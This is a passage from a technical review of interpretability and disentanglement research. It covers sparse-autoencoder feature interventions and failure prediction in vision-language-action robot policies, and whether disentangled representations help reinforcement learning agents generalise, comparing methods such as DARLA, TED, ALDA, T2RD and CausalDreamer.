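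The table gives the success rates after switching off single features, averaged over the features tested. For π0.5, the ranges cover four layers.

| Part of the policy | No edit | Event-ranked feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language part | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action part | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

Switching off random features could have less effect than switching off event-ranked ones simply because random features are less active, which makes the edit smaller. Edit size doesn't explain the result on OpenVLA, where switching off event-ranked features lowered success by 19 points and switching off features chosen only for high activity lowered it by less than five. In the action part of π0.5, however, switching off the most active features harmed performance as much as switching off the event-ranked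 ones.

These results show that the policies depend on the features, but not that each feature controls one factor. Jin and colleagues found that intervening on a feature reduced success by nearly the same amount on the task for which they had selected it and on other tasks. They conclude that many of the features take part in computations shared across tasks.

Amplifying features gave more specific results. In two bowl-placing tasks, increasing one feature per task by half made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 cm and 7.2 cm higher on average, and all 50 trials succeeded. These two features were the best of a handful tried for each task, and one came from the random group, so ranking features by events had not identified it.

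Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, named features more strictly. They chose names from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and accepted a name only if it was still at least 90% precise on new episodes. They then held a named feature at a fixed high value throughout an episode. For 12 of the 14 movement concepts they tested on OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps that moved in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Using random directions or other features instead had little effect.

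In π0.5, steering with a feature moved the arm along the axis in the feature's name, but in the opposite direction. Holding the "+x" feature at a high value lowered the share of steps in the +x direction from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 for random features. The researchers attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. The feature's name correctly predicted the robot's movement, but not the effect of steering with the feature.

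### Predicting failure from features

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten tasks, and 51.6% of the attempts succeeded. They used AUROC to measure how well the activations predicted failure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. Sparse features scored 0.81 and the raw activations 0.80.

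A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover, so the researchers looked for the point after which the policy almost never succeeded by restoring saved simulator states and letting it try again from each. Before that point, the score was 0.71 for sparse features and 0.65 for raw activations, with overlapping margins of error. A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures in time but went off in 64% of successful attempts. A less sensitive one reduced false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures.

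Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, typically with the robot almost motionless near its target. This is an association, since nobody changed the feature to see whether the robot would then succeed. Some of the overall predictive power may also come from recognizing the task, because OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put away a book but only 12% of attempts to put two pots on a stove.

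Ahmed and colleagues used their named features to build a failure alarm that also indicates what may have gone wrong. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active before "gripper near bowl", the alarm reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. On π0.5 in simulation, it scored 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 0.988 and 6% for an alarm that used all the activations. Its explanations were less reliable, giving the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, a limit the researchers attribute to their list of concepts. On a physical robot, the main version of the alarm was not clearly better than chance.

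### How reliable are the features?

An autoencoder may find just one of many possible sets of features rather than the network's own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

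Ahmed and colleagues found much better agreement, with two of their autoencoders for OpenVLA sharing 81–83% of their named features. The results are compatible, because they named only features that passed a strict test, and unstable features may be less likely to pass. They also used the kind of penalty in step 4, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than keeping a fixed number of features. An edit can show that the policy responds to a feature's direction even if the feature doesn't appear in every autoencoder. But if the list of features changes from run to run, we can't use it to count the policy's factors.

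Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious problems in SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks for comparing autoencoders trained on language models. Two of its scores, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, switch features off and measure the effect on a probe. With one common setting, Targeted Probe Perturbation averaged 0.094, but two results had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. When 500 features were switched off, both scores got worse as the autoencoders trained for longer. Only seven of the 34 measures tested clearly distinguished four similar autoencoders, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

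The most reliable score in the audit tests whether a few features can predict a concept. Like any probe, it can't show whether the network uses that concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that many features that mattered to a probe changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour, and only a smaller group changed both. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds that a feature with a stronger association doesn't necessarily have a larger effect when edited.

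Searching through thousands of features also produces false discoveries. If none of 32,768 features were related to a label, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 1,600 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls false discoveries with "knockoffs", artificial copies that have the same correlations as the real features but add no information about the label. A classifier receives both sets, and each feature's score is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A useless feature is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are false.

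Enkhbayar tested whether 512 very active features of a small language model were associated with the sentiment of film reviews. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 features passed. The target applies to the average over many repetitions, so the share of false discoveries in any one list can be higher. It also assumes that the features' activity is normally distributed, which is a rough approximation for features that are often exactly zero. The test may have missed weaker associations, so the other 383 features aren't necessarily noise, as Enkhbayar suggests they are. Because the method tests only association, an intervention is still needed to show whether the model uses a feature that passes.

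### What a successful intervention leaves open

If an edit changes the predicted behaviour, leaves other behaviour alone and has a much larger effect than a random edit of the same size, the policy's action depends on the edited direction under the test conditions. The policy may still not rely on that direction normally. Mini and colleagues chose the value +5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze, and Ahmed and colleagues held features at a fixed high value for whole episodes. A network may respond to such activations in ways it never would in ordinary use. Copying values from a real run avoids extreme numbers but can still produce impossible combinations, such as cheese inside a wall.

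An edit with no effect is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may carry the same information. In the vision and language part of π0.5, switching off single features hardly changed the robot's behaviour, although the robot needs to see its target. Jin and colleagues suggest that changing the behaviour may require editing several features at once. The two speed neurons in the driving network raise the same problem.

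An intervention also tests only the factors that someone thought to change. Moving the coin could not show whether the CoinRun agents were following the wall or just moving right, so Langosco and colleagues needed a separate test. Mini and colleagues explain the mouse's behaviour mainly by the cheese and the top-right corner, but in some mazes the mouse went to neither.

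## Do agents with more disentangled representations generalise better?

Agents with disentangled representations should cope better with unfamiliar conditions, and several methods that aim for disentanglement have beaten their baselines under such conditions. However, a large controlled study found no benefit from disentanglement itself after controlling for how well a small network could predict the underlying factors from each representation. These results are compatible, because separating the factors helps only if the policy uses that separation.

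### What the policy has to do

*DARLA* illustrates the idea with an agent that must pick up oranges and avoid apples. In training, oranges appear only in blue rooms and apples only in red ones. After training, oranges appear in red rooms and apples in blue ones. If the agent's representation mixes fruit and room colour, an orange in a red room produces an unfamiliar representation. If the representation has separate numbers for fruit and room colour, both numbers keep familiar values, and a policy that depends only on the fruit still works.

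The policy therefore has to ignore the room colour, and a disentangled code doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose the agent in the column task stores its column x and a number k for the background colour, which lies between 0 and 0.5 in training. Because columns are whole numbers, "go right while x is less than 5" and "go right while x + k is less than 5" give the same action in every training situation. With a new background where k is 4, the second rule stops the agent at column 1 instead of column 5, even though its code is perfectly disentangled.

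An agent with an entangled code can also succeed. If it stores p = x + k and q = x − k, the rule "go right while p + q is less than 10" works for every background, because k cancels out.

Disentanglement can still make it easier to learn to ignore the colour. Suppose training penalises the sum of the absolute values of the policy's weights. With the code (x, k), the penalty is 1 for a policy that uses x alone and 2 for one that uses x + k, so it favours ignoring the colour. With (p, q), the penalty is 1 both for a policy that uses p alone and for one that uses half of p plus half of q, so it no longer favours the policy that works for new backgrounds.

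The encoder must also handle the new colour correctly. If an unfamiliar background makes it encode the agent's position incorrectly, x changes too, and a policy that ignores k still fails.

### DARLA and the link with disentanglement scores

Four methods published between 2017 and 2025 show how differently researchers have tried to produce and use separated factors. DARLA, the earliest, trains its encoder before the policy. The encoder is a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder that minimises

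reconstruction error + β × KL( q(z | o) ‖ N(0, I) )

The second term measures how far the distribution of codes for an observation o is from a distribution of independent standard normal numbers. Setting β above 1 limits how much information the code can carry and makes the encoder more likely to represent different factors with different numbers. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a policy on its output.

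In one test, an agent in a 3D game collected cans and balloons and avoided hats and cakes. During policy training, it met cans and hats only in green rooms, but in the test they appeared in pink rooms. The encoder had already seen every object in both rooms, so the combination was new only to the policy. Other tests used a robot arm that had to reach an object, either in simulation with new object colours and camera angles or with a real arm.

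DARLA generally did better than agents with an entangled β-VAE or another autoencoder trained on the same images. The paper gives the median improvement as both "270.3%" and "2.7 times", but a 270.3% increase would mean 3.7 times the original performance.

The researchers also varied β and found a correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and performance in the 3D game test. But β changes both how much information the encoder keeps and how it arranges it. For the robot arm, DARLA's encoder used eight of its 32 numbers, while the entangled version used all 32. The policy may have performed better because it had fewer irrelevant details to rely on, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of disentanglement.

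Freezing the encoder also mattered. When the researchers kept training it with the policy, performance in new conditions fell on every task for A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With another algorithm, DQN, the agent did very well, and the researchers did not explain the difference.

### Learning from time and from correlated factors

*Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* presents temporal disentanglement (TED), which trains the encoder and policy together. A classifier takes the encoder's representations of two observations and predicts whether one came directly after the other. Some of the non-consecutive pairs come from different episodes, so the encoder has to represent properties that stay fixed during an episode, such as colours. Others come from different moments in the same episode, so the encoder also has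 to represent things that move.

The classifier computes a separate term for each number in the code and adds them up:

y = c + Σᵢ ( |aᵢzᵢ + bᵢzᵢ′ + dᵢ| − (eᵢzᵢ + gᵢ)² )

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the values of number i in the two observations, and the other letters are learned constants. The formula compares each number only with its own value in the other observation, which encourages the encoder to give each factor its own number.

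Dunion and colleagues trained agents on simulated control tasks with a narrow range of colours, then switched to new colours and let them keep learning. Agents with TED often kept their performance after the switch, and when they didn't, they generally recovered faster than the baselines. Replacing TED's classifier with an ordinary linear one reduced the benefit on a pole-balancing task, which suggests that comparing each number separately helped.

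The pattern in the disentanglement scores is less simple. To compute them, the researchers held one factor fixed in pairs of observations, varied the rest, and trained a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor. The table gives the classifier's accuracy. CURL, one of the baselines, learns by matching different altered versions of the same image.

| Task and base algorithm | Base alone | Base with TED | CURL |
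|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, RAD | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Finger, RAD | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Reach, RAD | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Cartpole, SVEA | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Walker, SVEA | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Reach, SVEA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

TED raised the disentanglement score of its base algorithm every time. But CURL scored higher than TED in two of the six comparisons, and Dunion and colleagues report that TED recovered faster than the baselines. A method with a higher score therefore doesn't always generalise better. They suggest that performance can still drop at first because the policy puts unnecessary weight on colour, as in the x + k example.

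TED assumes independent factors, so its developers proposed another method, CMID, for factors that are correlated in training. Their blog post *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* explains that it minimises the conditional mutual information

I( zᵢ ; the other numbers in the code | earlier codes and actions )

Suppose most long poles in training are red and most short ones are blue, so colour helps predict length. Once earlier frames have revealed a pole's length, its colour adds no further information about it. CMID can therefore represent colour and length separately without penalising their correlation.

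One test of CMID used pairs of control objects that needed different policies and usually had different colours, then reversed the correlation between object and colour. An agent that identifies the object by its colour will choose the wrong policy after the reversal. Agents with CMID lost little or no performance, and they also outperformed agents with only the base algorithm, SVEA, before the reversal.

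### Replacing unfamiliar values with familiar ones

Associative Latent DisentAnglement (ALDA) deals with the unfamiliar number itself, so the policy doesn't have to ignore it. Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, train an autoencoder along with the policy and give each of the code's 12 numbers its own list of learned values. The encoder's output eⱼ for number j is then replaced by a weighted average of the values vⱼₖ in its list:

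zⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖvⱼₖ, where wⱼₖ ∝ exp( −β |eⱼ − vⱼₖ| )

Here β is a different setting from the one in the β-VAE. When it is large, almost all the weight falls on the nearest value. In the column task, if the list for the background contains 0, 0.25 and 0.5, a new background with k = 4 becomes 0.5. The faulty rule "go right while x + k is less than 5" then works again. This repair requires disentanglement, because replacing an unfamiliar value of p would also change the information about x.

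The same step can do harm when the unfamiliar value matters. For example, if a goal is farther away than any the agent has seen, replacing its position with the nearest familiar one can send the agent to the wrong place.

Batra and Sukhatme tested agents on four simulated control tasks with extreme colours, or with a shaking camera and a video playing in the background. ALDA did better than DARLA and every other baseline except SVEA. SVEA had trained on images with varied photographs laid over them, which probably made the test conditions more familiar. All the methods did much worse with the shaking camera and background video.

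These tasks had no list of factors for computing a disentanglement score, so the researchers changed one number in the code at a time and looked at the reconstructed images. A number typically controlled one aspect of the robot, such as a joint angle. This supports the claim that the code is at least partly disentangled, but the study doesn't measure whether more disentangled versions generalise better. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) extends ALDA to robots that learn by imitation and reports similar gains.

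### Separating only what matters for the task

A 2026 method separates two groups of information instead of individual factors. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, divide the code into a task-relevant part μ and an irrelevant part ε, and give the policy only μ. Their method, T2RD, has three training objectives:

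- An image and a visually altered copy of it should have the same μ.
- The μ from the altered copy, combined with the ε from the original, should reproduce the original's full internal representation.
- The μ from the altered copy, combined with the action, should predict the next μ.

Wang and colleagues include the last objective because a feature can persist through visual changes without being useful for control, as a robot's shadow might. They also alter the images in two ways, by blending in photographs of other scenes or by distorting colours and textures.

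T2RD had the best reported result in nine of the 15 combinations of five control tasks and three kinds of change. We can compare it with three of the other methods by averaging the published returns over the five tasks. SGQN learns to focus on relevant pixels, and PIE-G uses an encoder trained on a large collection of photographs.

| Method | New colours | Easier video backgrounds | Harder video backgrounds |
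|---|---|---|---|
| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| PIE-G | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SVEA | 889 | 848 | 470 |

T2RD has the highest average for new colours, but SGQN's average is higher than T2RD's for the harder videos. With those videos, T2RD scores clearly higher than SGQN on cartpole (725 against 544) but far lower on walking (444 against 739). Explicitly splitting the code is therefore competitive, but it doesn't consistently beat other ways of excluding irrelevant information.

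T2RD also changes what the policy receives, so its results don't test whether disentanglement helps a policy that is given the whole code. The method doesn't try to separate factors within μ either, so a robot's joint angles could all be mixed together there.

### Ten thousand policies for a robot finger

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) tested disentanglement more directly in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* by training 240 encoders and comparing them on the same tasks. They used β-VAEs and a related method that learns from pairs of images, and trained the encoders on images of a three-jointed robot finger and a cube. Each encoder represented an image as ten numbers, and the images varied in seven factors: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour.

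They froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies to touch the cube or push it to a target, using four cube colours. Some tests used four other colours from the encoder's training data, and others used colours that were new to both the encoder and the policies. They also replaced the cube with a sphere and ran some of the policies on a real robot.

On the reaching task, some disentanglement scores had a weak correlation with success when only the policy faced new colours. There was no such correlation when the colours were also new to the encoder. Disentangled codes also tend to be more informative, so the researchers checked whether informativeness explained the weak link:

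1. They trained a small neural network to predict the factors from each encoder's code and recorded its accuracy.
2. For each encoder, they used the five encoders with the most similar accuracy to predict how successful its policies should be.
3. They subtracted this prediction from the actual success.
4. They checked whether the remainder was still correlated with disentanglement.

For example, if an encoder's policies succeed 90% of the time and those of encoders with similar accuracy succeed 88% of the time, the remainder is two percentage points. If disentanglement had a benefit beyond accuracy, more disentangled encoders would tend to have larger remainders, but the correlations disappeared once accuracy was accounted for. Results for pushing were similar.

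Träuble and colleagues also considered whether the policies were failing to use disentanglement. They repeated all the experiments with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights in the policy's first layer, like the one in the column example. The penalty improved performance with new colours, but the gain had no clear link with disentanglement.

A better predictor of success was the score of a small network trained to read the factors from codes for some cube colours and tested on other colours. This score predicted how well policies coped with similar changes, including the move from simulation to the real robot. Training the small network also takes only about a thousandth of the computing needed to train a policy to reach the cube.

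The adjustment may remove part of the effect it is meant to test. As with any probe, the small network's accuracy depends partly on how easily it can extract the factors. If disentanglement helps policies by making the factors easier to extract, comparing only encoders with similar accuracy hides that benefit. The result is therefore strong evidence that disentanglement has no further benefit in these tasks, but weaker evidence that it has no benefit at all.

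The study also doesn't cover encoders that learn together with the policy, as in TED and ALDA. All its encoders were autoencoders trained on still images, and all its policies used the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers expected other encoders and algorithms to show similar trends but didn't test this. They measured performance immediately after a change, while one of TED's main reported benefits was faster recovery with further training.

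### A world model with four groups

*CausalDreamer*, a 2026 workshop submission, tests this question in a world model. The researchers took a pretrained model with 350 million parameters and divided its code into the four groups described earlier. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and a reward predictor takes only the two reward-relevant groups as input. The researchers then retrained the part of the model that predicts future codes and used its predictions to plan actions.

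In the table, a score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 1 matches an expert. The rows for backgrounds, objects and mazes are averages of the published results for the six altered tasks.

| Tasks | Pretrained model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten clean tasks, seen in training | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six altered versions of clean tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| New background (two of the six) | 0.088 | 0.246 |
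| New object (one of the six) | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| New maze layout (three of the six) | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

CausalDreamer did better with new backgrounds and a new object, but worse with new maze layouts. Neither model was meaningfully better than random actions in the new environments.

The altered tasks have higher averages than the clean ones because they include a larger share of mazes, which both models handle relatively well. For a fairer comparison, on just the six clean tasks that have altered versions, CausalDreamer averages 0.324 and the pretrained model 0.291. The alterations therefore lower CausalDreamer's average by about 0.02 and the pretrained model's by about 0.05, which is consistent with CausalDreamer generalising somewhat better.

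The evidence is thin, though. The researchers ran one episode per task on each of 20 random seeds and reported no significance tests. Much of the gain on clean tasks comes from one task, in which a robot finger turns an object. Without that task, the averages would be 0.195 and 0.187.

Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain on clean tasks. A control model with the same extra training but without the four groups scored 0.167, though on only the first ten seeds. The researchers didn't report the control's results on altered tasks, so extra training could still explain part of the gain there. The control also kept the original code, while CausalDreamer learned a new one partly by predicting reward, so reward information in the code could have helped whether or not the groups were separate.

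When the researchers changed only the background, 79% of the change in the code fell in the reward-irrelevant groups on one task and 74% on another, compared with 44% and 46% for the corresponding parts of the original code. The new code therefore partly separates the background from reward-relevant information. But the planner estimates reward with a different predictor that can use all four groups, so its estimates may still depend on the background.

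### Why the findings differ

One likely reason is how much the irrelevant factor varied in training. In the robot finger study, the cube had one of four colours, chosen at random in every episode. A policy that relied on colour could therefore lose reward, and training could correct it even if its representation was entangled. In the column task, if k had ranged from 0 to 4 in training, the rule "go right while x + k is less than 5" would have failed during training. Disentanglement can help more when training has a narrower range of colours, as in the TED experiments, or a misleading correlation, as in the CMID experiments.

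Träuble and colleagues compared encoders with different degrees of disentanglement, while most studies that report gains compared a new method with existing ones. A new method usually changes several things at once. ALDA, for example, also replaces unfamiliar values and strongly penalises large weights in its autoencoder, so disentanglement may account for only part of its advantage.

The reaching task may also have been too easy to reveal a small benefit. Almost all the policies succeeded in training, and many still did when the object changed. With the sphere in familiar colours, every policy brought the finger to within 5 cm of it on average. However, the pushing task was harder and led to the same conclusion.

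### Generalising without the true factors

Even a large gain in generalisation is weak evidence that an agent has found the true factors. An encoder that discards the background colour will handle new backgrounds well without having separated colour from other factors. Simple changes to training can also improve generalisation. In the robot finger study, adding noise to the encoder's training images improved performance with colours new to the encoder and on the real robot.

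Batra and Sukhatme argue that an agent can be immune to irrelevant changes only if no number in its code mixes relevant and irrelevant factors. As stated, this seems too strong, because the agent that stores p = x + k and q = x − k mixes position and colour in both numbers but can still ignore the colour by adding p and q, which gives 2x.

A test with new backgrounds also can't show how the agent represents anything other than the background. The (x, y) and (u, v) agents would handle a new background equally well if each stored the background colour in a separate number that its policy ignored.
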